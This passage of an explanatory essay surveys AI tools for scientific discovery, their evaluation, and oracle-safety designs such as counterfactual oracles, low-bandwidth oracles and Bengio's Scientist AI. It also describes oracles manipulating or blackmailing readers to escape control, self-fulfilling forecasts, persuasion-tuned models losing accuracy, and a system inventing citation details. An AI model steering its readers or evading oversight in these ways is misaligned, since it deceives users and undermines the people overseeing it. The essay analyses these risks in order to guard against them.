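These tests score a program on how well it predicts what scientists will do, so a program that models the scientists should do even better. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) describes such a program. Sourati and Evans reasoned that a researcher can connect a material to a property only after coming across both, by reading or through colleagues. Their program takes random walks through a network of papers, authors, materials and properties. Each walk starts at a property, jumps to a random paper that mentions it, picks a material or an author from that paper, jumps to another paper about that material or by that author, and repeats. If the walks often reach a material, researchers who study the property will probably soon think of that material.

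This roughly doubled the precision of Word2vec's predictions for energy materials. For COVID-19, Sourati and Evans had each method pick 50 drugs or vaccines using literature from before 2020. Within a year, 36 to 38 percent of the picks from their own methods had entered clinical trials, compared with 10 percent of Word2vec's picks from text alone. The program also predicted who would make discoveries. On average, 40 percent of the 50 authors it ranked most likely to discover new thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials did so within a year.

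Someone with a stubborn problem has little use for a list of what specialists will try next anyway. Sourati and Evans therefore added a dial, β, that runs from −1 to 1 and combines a hypothesis's plausibility, measured with word embeddings, with its distance from the researchers who might think of it. A formula that behaves as they describe is

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance.

At β = 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favor hypotheses people are likely to think of, and positive values favor what Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses, which join fields that share few researchers. At either extreme, plausibility no longer counts, so the suggestions may be absurd.

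As β rose above zero, people published far fewer of the predicted discoveries and generally took longer to publish those they did. By the end of the study, nobody had made any of the COVID-19 discoveries predicted with β above 0.4. Yet the hypotheses' average quality held up until β reached about 0.4, and in the cases Sourati and Evans examined, it initially rose above the average for published discoveries. They recommend values between 0.2 and 0.3 and conclude that scientists crowd around old successes and leave good ideas untried.

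They measured quality through calculations, such as simulated electrical properties and networks of interacting proteins, rather than experiments. Some of the gaps may also exist because specialists avoided a combination that they know fails or that contains mercury, and nobody recorded the reason in a form that a program can use. Sourati and Evans suggest adding such negative knowledge in future work. A positive β still seems the better choice for a problem that specialists in its field have failed to solve for decades.

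### Co-Scientist and Kosmos

Current systems use language models to read the papers, propose the connections and judge them. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google built on its Gemini model. A scientist writes the research goal in ordinary language and adds any constraints, such as the equipment in the laboratory. Several copies of the model with different instructions then work on the goal. Google calls these copies agents, but to the scientist the system works much like an oracle, since it searches, calculates and returns a written proposal.

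The process has three phases, which Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) calls generating, debating and evolving ideas. In the generating phase, the model searches the web, summarizes earlier work and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. Another component groups similar hypotheses so that the system doesn't work on many versions of the same idea.

Next, a quick review without any searching discards obvious failures, and a fuller one checks the rest against the literature. A "deep verification" review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and evaluates each separately. For a chain from A to C, this would mean checking the link from A to B and the link from B to C separately, as a careful reader would do with Swanson's argument.

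The system then ranks the reviewed hypotheses in a tournament. Each starts with a rating of 1,200 under Elo, the rating system used in chess. The model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one, after a simulated debate if both rank highly. Each result raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. In the usual Elo formula, the expected chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings, so a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 percent of the time. The system combines, simplifies and extends the top-ranked hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament. It also collects the faults that reviewers keep finding and adds them to the instructions for the next round, so it can improve without retraining.

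A tournament can rank hypotheses without an absolute scale of merit, which nobody has. But the model that wrote the hypotheses also judges them, so a high rating shows only that it ranked a hypothesis above its rivals. If Gemini reproduces a misconception from the literature, it will do so in every round. Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation now goes to verifying claims against papers and databases, which reduces this problem where the relevant facts have been published.

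Edison Scientific's Kosmos needs both a question and a dataset. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours. In each cycle, the system starts up to ten parallel tasks, some of which search the literature while others write and run code to analyze the data. It adds summaries of the results to a shared, structured record, which the developers call a world model, and uses this record to choose the next tasks. An average run reads 1,500 papers in 36 literature tasks and executes 42,000 lines of code in 166 analysis tasks. It ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

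The shared record addresses a problem much like the one Swanson saw in science. The 36 literature tasks are like specialists who have each read about 40 papers. If one summary mentions viscosity and another omits it as a minor detail, the system will probably miss the connection even though it has read both papers. Designers have to choose between short summaries, which are easy to combine, and long ones, which keep details that might turn out to matter. Working from a dataset lets Kosmos test some ideas immediately, but it also makes the system better suited to a scientist with unexplained measurements than to someone who has only a question.

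### Training models to make the connection

Co-Scientist and Kosmos use general models and rely on how the work is organized. Two projects from 2026 instead train a model for part of the task.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a model summaries of two "parent" papers and asks for the main insight of a later paper that built on both. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,335 examples from before July 2023, all about language and computing. For each example, the model wrote eight candidate insights, another model scored their similarity to the real insight from 1 to 10, and training reinforced the higher-scoring candidates. The researchers tested the trained model on 7,504 examples from later papers in eight fields, including physics, economics and biology.

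Before this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75, meaning roughly that it found the right topic but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. The trained version, GIANTS-4B, scored 34 percent higher than Gemini 3 Pro. A model assigned the scores, but they agreed fairly well with two doctoral students' ratings of 60 insights (a rank correlation of 0.76). So it appears that a small model can learn to combine findings, and that the skill transfers between fields.

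But this is only half of Swanson's task. He-Yueya and colleagues chose the parent papers by having a model read the later paper and pick out two papers it had combined. In Swanson's case, that would mean being given the fish oil and Raynaud's papers and asked what follows from them. The other half is finding the right two papers among millions, which the 50 million pairs make difficult.

Chang and colleagues start from single findings instead. Their system, ForeSCITE, turns about three million conclusions from biomedical abstracts into embeddings of 1,024 numbers each and sorts them into 407 topics. Within each topic, a simple classifier learns to tell older conclusions from newer ones, with about 85 percent accuracy. The classifier gives a direction, d, in which the topic has been moving. ForeSCITE moves the embedding x of an existing conclusion a chosen distance α in that direction, to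 x + αd, and uses a language model to turn the new point into a sentence.

A larger α produced more new pairs of entities, but the share that later appeared in the literature was highest at intermediate values. Chang and colleagues also generated 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells to attack cancer. GPT-5 gave 704 of them the lowest possible novelty score. Two cell biologists reviewed the 240 that it rated most novel and judged 37, or 2.5 percent of the original list, to be both new and plausible. That yield may be worthwhile when hypotheses are so easy to generate. But extending a trend is nearly the opposite of searching for alien hypotheses. The papers on Raynaud's, for example, showed no trend towards studying fish oil.

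### What time-slice tests can and cannot show

Most of these methods got their reputation from time-slice tests. The tester hides everything published after a certain date from the system, asks it for predictions and counts how many later findings it predicted. The usual measures are precision, the share of predictions that come true, and recall, the share of later findings that the system predicted. The test is cheap, needs no laboratory and can check thousands of predictions at once.

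The results depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Chang and colleagues calculated two chance baselines. Pairs drawn uniformly at random came true 0.00095 percent of the time. When they drew well-connected entities more often, the rate rose to 0.689 percent, about 725 times higher, though the only biological information this method uses is which terms are popular. A system can therefore far outperform random pairs merely by favoring well-known genes and common diseases. Tshitoyan and colleagues likewise found that their eightfold advantage fell to threefold when they compared their predictions with materials that have a band gap, as most thermoelectrics do.

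Leakage is a worse problem for language models. Tshitoyan and colleagues could train each set of embeddings from scratch on old abstracts, but few people can afford to do this with a large model, and telling a model to ignore everything after 2020 doesn't remove what it has learned. In the GIANTS experiment, the July 2023 cut-off applied only to the additional training. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so its original training may have included some of the test papers. That wouldn't easily explain why GIANTS-4B beat Qwen3-4B, since both had the same original training, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

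Testers can avoid most leakage by checking predictions only against papers published after the model's training ended. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* with Theorizer, a system that reads up to 100 papers on a question and proposes general laws. They gave it literature up to June 2025 and checked its predictions against papers from the following six months. That is a very short test period. Two of the good predictions from 2009 in the thermoelectrics study took eight or nine years to appear in the literature, so a six-month test would have missed them.

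Their results also show that the test favors links people were about to find anyway. When Jansen and colleagues asked for accurate laws, later papers contained relevant evidence on 51 percent of them, and the average precision was 90 percent. When they asked for novel laws, precision fell to 61 percent, and only 16 percent of the laws had any relevant evidence. Nobody had run the experiments needed to judge the other 84 percent. A tester who counts those laws as failures will prefer systems that propose what researchers are already likely to study. Swanson's hypothesis would also have counted as a failure if no one had happened to try fish oil on Raynaud's patients.

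Even a hit can mean less than it seems to, because testers choose events that software can recognize.

| Test | What counted as a hit | What a hit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tshitoyan and colleagues | An abstract mentions the material with a thermoelectric term | Whether the material performs well |
| Sourati and Evans, COVID-19 | A clinical trial of the drug or vaccine begins | Whether it works |
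| Chang and colleagues | Both entities appear together in later literature | Whether one affects the other, and in which direction |
| Jansen and colleagues | A model judges that a later paper supports the prediction | Whether the model read the paper correctly |

Hydroxychloroquine entered many COVID-19 trials in 2020, so a program that predicted those trials would have scored well even though the drug did not help patients.

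Another way to prevent leakage is to ask about a result that a laboratory has obtained but not yet published, as the developers of both Co-Scientist and Kosmos did. The answer can't be in the training data unless an earlier paper disclosed it. However, people still reached that result without the system. Scoring a hypothesis that nobody else was going to try requires running the experiment.

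## Getting answers that do not steer the people who ask

In a time-slice test, scientists never see the predictions, so the predictions can't affect what they study. But people consult a working oracle in order to act on its answers. If it predicts that researchers will study some material, laboratories may study it because they read the prediction, and so make the prediction come true. The oracle would then have changed what happened without deceiving anyone.

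Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the more worrying case of an oracle with its own goals, which might trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control. They assume a worst case in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence and at least one possible answer would let it escape, and look for rewards that would still make it useful. But an oracle can do harm without wanting to escape, even through a simple forecast.

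### Self-fulfilling answers

Suppose a charity asks an oracle how likely its vaccination campaign is to succeed, and the donors will read the reply. If the oracle reports a chance under 50 percent, donors leave and the campaign succeeds with probability 0.02. Otherwise they stay, and the probability is 0.8. An accurate report p has to remain accurate after people have read it:

P(event | answer = p) = p

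Heitzig (2026) calls this condition self-consistency in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Both 0.02 and 0.8 satisfy it. A report of 0.3 doesn't, because donors would leave and the chance would be 0.02. The campaign therefore has two self-fulfilling answers, which come true because people read them and act on them.

Other questions have no self-consistent answer. If a report of 50 percent or more made volunteers complacent and cut the chance to 30 percent, while a lower report made them work harder and raised it to 70 percent, every report would be wrong. According to Heitzig, economists showed in 1954 that correct public predictions can exist, using a theorem that applies when people's reactions vary continuously with the prediction. The theorem doesn't guarantee only one correct prediction.

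When there are two, the scoring rule may decide between them. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and suppose that training rewards a low squared error. If the oracle reports the true chance q, its expected squared error is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

This is about 0.02 for the report of 0.02 and 0.16 for the report of 0.8, so an oracle that minimizes its error will report 0.02. The donors then leave, the campaign almost certainly fails, and the oracle's record looks excellent. The scoring rule favors failure only because failure is easier to predict in this example.

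*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a predictor that accounts for its own influence can improve its score by making the world more predictable. Highly predictable worlds aren't generally good ones, since dead people, for instance, are easier to predict than living ones. Readers' refusal to bring about bad forecasts would favor forecasts that merely look good to them. Readers may also bring about a bad outcome that none of them wants. A donor who expects a campaign to collapse has a good reason to give elsewhere, even if every donor would prefer that everyone kept giving.

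It is unclear whether current language models behave this way. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's predictions never influenced the text it learned from, so this training neither rewards nor penalizes accounting for such influence. The incentive is much clearer when developers score a system on events that happen after people have read its answers.

This is less of a problem for questions about nature. An oracle's answer can't change whether fish oil makes blood less viscous, but it can affect which line of research succeeds, because money and talented people may follow the answer. Someone looking for a missing connection can avoid much of the problem by asking about substances and mechanisms rather than about what researchers or patients will do.

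### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design removes the reward for influencing readers. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. Usually the operators shut it down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic checker then waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

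R = I_E × S(F, o),

where E is the event that the system erases the answer, I_E is 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting its true expectation of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², works. Since only unread answers earn anything, the best answer is E(F | E), the value the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer. An answer that talked its readers into releasing the oracle would earn nothing.

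Suppose the vaccination campaign has a 0.5 chance of success if nobody reads the forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25, which is higher than for either self-fulfilling answer. But the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by reporting 0.02 because that report can't make donors leave.

In the usual case, though, the donors do read the report. They see 0.5 and stay, and the chance of success becomes 0.8. Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it is not in a world where nobody reads it. A slightly lower forecast would also have changed the outcome in this example. If the chance without a reader had been 0.49, the oracle would have reported 0.49, the donors would have left, and the chance would have fallen to 0.02, even though the oracle had no incentive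 to ruin the campaign.

A small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows the same gap. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent answer, which remains correct when published, is 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero on predictions nobody read, but not on published ones.

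Heitzig's objection is correct, but the counterfactual answer can still be useful. A charity that understands what the 0.5 means can treat it as a baseline and estimate separately how donors will react, though this leaves people to do the harder part of the forecast themselves.

After an answer is erased, the operators can't simply ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate how people would react to the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues raise a harder version of this problem, in which other AI systems predict what the unread answer would have been and people act on those predictions. They conclude that the oracle probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI. That world becomes less like the real one as AI spreads.

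### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design restricts the answer itself. A low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a short list of answers fixed in advance, all of which people have judged safe to read. Choosing among 1,000 options conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is far too little for an argument, a threat or a computer program. In one of their examples, the oracle picks the stock that it expects to perform best over the next week, and its reward is

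R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and r(o) is the chosen stock's rank at the end of the week. The best stock earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The reward has to be episodic, which means that the oracle tries to maximize only its score on the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look harmless. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. Suppose people consider 5-bit answers safe but need to choose among 1,024 options, which takes 10 bits. They might ask each oracle for half of the answer. If they can't check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message.

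Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling ones, because people read the answer before the outcome determines its score. Suppose the charity accepts only "success" or "failure", and donors react to "failure" as they would to a reported chance of success under 50 percent. Announcing "failure" would then be right 98 percent of the time, and announcing "success" 80 percent. The oracle would therefore choose "failure", and that one-bit answer would ruin the campaign. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle announces it.

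They also suggest a way to ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. A funder pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Without the comparison, a project might look like a good choice merely because the oracle's answer brought it funding.

### Asking for a solution

Neither design was built for a request like "Find a treatment for Raynaud's disease." A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length, but its proposals for this request would have to be scored without anyone having read them. Software can do that for a formal proof or a cap set. A drug would need a trial, and the people running it would have to know what they were testing. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that even asking only whether a treatment works requires a real test of that treatment after an erasure.

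A low-bandwidth oracle can't write a proposal, but it suits missing connections better than most open-ended problems because the answer can be very short. Picking one of 10,000 medical concepts takes about 13 bits, and picking one of Every Cure's 75 million pairs of drugs and diseases takes about 26. An oracle limited to a list of substances could have answered "fish oil" in 1986, and people could then have looked for the reasons in published papers. They would have gone without the oracle's explanation, which is a serious loss when the chain of reasoning is long, but they would have judged the idea by the papers rather than by prose the oracle had written to persuade them.

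Hubinger and colleagues propose another method for people who want the whole argument. They treat a language model as a predictor of documents and ask it to predict useful work that people might write, such as a future research paper. Someone might give the model the journal, date and title of a 2050 review of treatments for Raynaud's and let it continue the text. Their own example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but they expect the method and its problems to apply to other hard tasks.

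In their trials with GPT-3.5, the output depended heavily on the wording of the request. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution, as a real article with that title probably would. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output at least claimed to present a solution, but they couldn't tell whether it was the best the model could produce. A related model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. A request for a paper from 2050 may therefore produce what a present-day author would write when imitating such a paper.

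A more serious problem is that the model may infer that a manipulative AI wrote the paper it is asked to produce. An exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by a person in 1990, but almost certainly by a machine in 2022. Likewise, the better the requested paper, the more likely the model is to infer that an AI wrote it, and some of the AIs that might have written it would aim to manipulate their readers. The model could then produce its best guess at a manipulative text without having that aim itself. If the requested paper is improbable enough, such as a complete solution to alignment within a year, a deceptive AI may be one of the likelier authors.

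Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for more than the model can do, and suggest describing worlds in which the authors are human. Requests for missing connections fit this advice fairly well. A competent person who had read both literatures could have written Swanson's fish oil paper, so a request for it, unlike a request for a cure for every vascular disease by next year, wouldn't require an implausible author.

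### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to train a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own and no stake in the effects of its answers. They call it Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

An ordinary language model may learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote its training text. Scientist AI's training data would mostly record that a source made a claim, without labeling the claim true or false. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs would count as facts. A component called the Predictor would use these records to estimate the probability that any given statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a set of starting probabilities on the data using Bayes' rule.

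The Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalize or select a version of the Predictor because of how releasing its answers affects, or might affect, the world. This rules out both reinforcement learning on later outcomes and choosing among saved versions by their error after deployment. People may add records of these outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

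The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers. For the vaccination campaign, it would estimate a 0.02 chance of success if the system releases a forecast of 0.02, and a 0.8 chance if it releases a forecast of 0.8. Its training would not lead it to favor either. Separate code, called the Scaffold, then has to choose between them using written criteria that people can audit. One criterion Bengio and colleagues suggest is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would select 0.8.

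So the answer still steers the donors, but according to a rule that people wrote and others can dispute. This is better than steering them by an error score that happens to favor failure. But whoever writes the rule gains considerable power, as does whoever controls access to the oracle.

### What the Scientist AI theorem proves

The Scaffold also includes a Guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the Guardrail in place, would raise the risk of that harm past a fixed threshold. They then group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the Bayesian target. Their main theorem says that at every step of training,

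P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the random start of training, and C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 1,000. If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

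The proof averages over the bands and applies the two limits, which takes only a few lines. The only difficult part is showing that the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. This is an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the probability is so small almost entirely because the example assumes independence, and neural networks make errors that share causes. A Predictor with one mistaken belief, such as that flattering a vulnerable user is harmless, might make all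 10,000 errors.

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out. If being dangerous happened to correlate with a feature that training rewards, training could still make dangerous Predictors more common. Researchers can search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but finding none wouldn't show that R_shell is low.

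The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain too little evidence of some hazard, even an ideal Predictor may underestimate it. The full safety case assumes that the Guardrail would be adequate with an ideal Predictor, and it leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and harm from several Predictors interacting. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into attributed claims has to achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm for it. Their argument for the design is conditional, and the design still needs testing in a working system.

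Scientist AI would suit a closed search, where someone already suspects a connection. If someone suspected that fish oil reduces attacks of Raynaud's, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, perhaps about blood viscosity, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each is to be true. If nobody suspected the connection yet, the Scaffold would have to generate candidates and decide which to pursue. Bengio and colleagues deliberately put any such agency in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it.

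### Set-valued answers

Heitzig proposes a way to choose among self-fulfilling answers without weighing one outcome against another. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the chance of the event if readers adopt C′, some part of the answer, and act on it. Whichever part they adopt, the resulting chance still lies within the answer. The answer also contains no value that some such reading wouldn't produce. Several sets may qualify, but a theorem guarantees a smallest one, and the oracle has to report that. If announcing the answer makes no difference to the event, the set shrinks to the usual single number.

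The version that reports an interval is the easiest to apply. For the vaccination campaign, the calculation starts from 0.5, the chance when the oracle gives no information. If donors read 0.5, they stay and the chance becomes 0.8, so the interval must run from 0.5 to 0.8. We assume that announcing an interval never produces a chance outside the range that its individual values would produce. Every value from 0.5 to 0.8 leads to a chance of 0.8, so the interval doesn't need to be wider. The oracle reports 0.5 to 0.8, and the campaign's actual chance is 0.8.

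Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant that has to include every self-fulfilling value. In this example it would report 0.02 to 0.8, which accurately reflects the possibilities but wouldn't help a donor much.

The smallest interval depends heavily on its starting point, which is an estimate of what would happen if the oracle stayed silent. If that estimate is 0.49, donors who read it would leave, and the oracle would report 0.02 to 0.49. A difference of one percentage point in the estimate decides whether the children get vaccinated. The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, as Heitzig intended, but it doesn't make the result any better for the charity. It also requires estimates of how people would react to answers that nobody announces, and Heitzig leaves open how to obtain them.

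### The tool AI debate

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a system can be useful without being an agent. He criticized the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with AI risk, for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents*, a later discussion of his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reproduces his definitions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world.

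Critics replied that this works for routes because the problem is narrow. To recommend an action on a general problem, a system has to search through many possible actions, predict their results and rank them. It would then be doing most of what an agent does, and a person in a hurry would do the rest by carrying out whatever it recommended. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, a tool asked to prevent human suffering might return one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first, but people might accept a plan with hundreds of steps and a disaster hidden in one of them.

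*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it simpler to predict. The second possibility is the vaccination example on a larger scale.

The critics seem right that useful answers often require planning, but a system can plan without choosing its words for their effect on the reader. A route planner compares roads by travel time without considering which description of a road would make the driver most likely to take it. This separation fails when the reader's behavior is part of what the system has to optimize. If a charity asks for the plan that will vaccinate the most children, the best-scoring plan might include telling donors that success is certain. A question about which published findings bear on blood viscosity also requires a system that can plan a search, but it gives the system much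 less reason to plan how to influence people.

### Models selected for persuasion

Developers can also directly select answers for their effect on readers, and experiments have measured how this affects accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

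One method used a reward model trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models from Meta's Llama family, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and slightly lowered the share of accurate claims, by 2.22 percentage points. Another method trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

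Larger gains in persuasion came with larger losses in accuracy. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that changed between the two versions, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the differences. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 29.7 percent of claims were inaccurate across the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, compared with 16.0 percent on average.

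Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. The persuasive models made more factual claims, about 22 per conversation compared with an average of 5.6, and the number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may arise because a model that has to produce many relevant facts runs out of true ones.

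These models were told to argue for a political position, whereas someone looking for a missing connection wants to learn whether it is real. The result is still a reason for caution about ordinary feedback, because a developer who keeps the answers readers find most convincing is also selecting for an effect on the reader, and may end up with a model that tells its judges what they want to hear. Consequence-invariant training would forbid selecting the Predictor that way.

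The format of an answer also affects how persuasive it is. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. At least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now also better than human experts at persuading people in written conversation. Someone worried about being steered could ask for a single written answer with its sources and take any further questions to those sources, but they would lose the chance to cross-examine the oracle.

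## Checking that an answer is correct, new and on the question

People who get an answer from an oracle have to check it for more than mistakes. A correct answer may be decades old, or may be about a slightly different question from the one they asked. Mathematics is a good place to study these checks because a proof can settle whether an answer is correct, whereas in medicine or materials science that usually takes an experiment.

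The best-documented attempts involve questions posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website and marking each as open or solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, reports that the site had grown to 1,217 problems, 652 of them open.

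### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that the site listed as open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and he had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of the papers.

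The model's answers were correct and on the question, and the site's own curator had missed them, but Weil mistakenly announced them as new. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, undersold the model's work by writing that it had simply scraped answers off the internet. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao thought such models were then most helpful for literature searches like this one.

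### A sweep of 700 problems

Announcements like Weil's rarely mention failed attempts, so we can't use them to estimate how often an oracle's answers pass checking. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the failures too in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. From December 2 to 9, 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia both wrote and checked its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose.

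Mathematicians then quickly reviewed the answers that had passed this check. Most of these reviewers were not specialists in the problem they were judging, and they accepted that they might misjudge some answers. They left 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed its own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 |
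| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The other 12 answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5 percent) had fundamental flaws, although Aletheia's own check had passed all of them. The check was still useful because it cut the number of answers to review by 70 percent, and the team couldn't have read all 700. We don't know how many good answers it rejected, because the mathematicians looked only at those that passed.

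Even a correct answer could contain errors. For problem 1105, Aletheia cited the right work but invented publication details for an unpublished manuscript. For problem 591, it added a result with an invalid argument.

### Valid answers to the wrong question

In 50 of its 63 technically correct answers, Aletheia solved a different problem from the one Erdős meant, and often a trivial one. This was usually because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those conventions.

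"Convolution" is one of these terms. A convolution combines two functions f and g by adding up products of the form f(a)g(b). Additive convolution uses the pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with ab = n. For n = 6, the additive version includes f(2)g(4) and the Dirichlet version includes f(2)g(3). A theorem about one may be easy to prove and have no bearing on the other.

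In other cases the statement was faulty, because someone had copied it wrongly or Erdős had left out a condition. Problem 75 is to find a certain kind of graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The graph must need uncountably many colors if joined points are to have different colors, but every large finite part of it must contain many points with no lines between them. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated, using a theorem published in 2020. Outside experts then explained that Erdős had also wanted the graph to have no more points than the number of colors it needs. Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted this condition, although he included it in two other papers.

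An answer that seems too easy is therefore a reason to reread the question, in other fields as well as in mathematics. An oracle asked which substances make blood less viscous might correctly name several that do so in a test tube, when the person asking wanted to know which ones do so in patients.

### The search for earlier solutions

Feng and colleagues spent the longest on the last step, finding out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. They had expected the proofs to be the hard part.

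Problem 397 illustrates the difference in effort. It asks whether products of certain numbers can be equal in only finitely many ways. The numbers are the central binomial coefficients C(2m, m), which count the ways to choose m things from 2m. Aletheia answered no and gave a formula that generates infinitely many examples, beginning with

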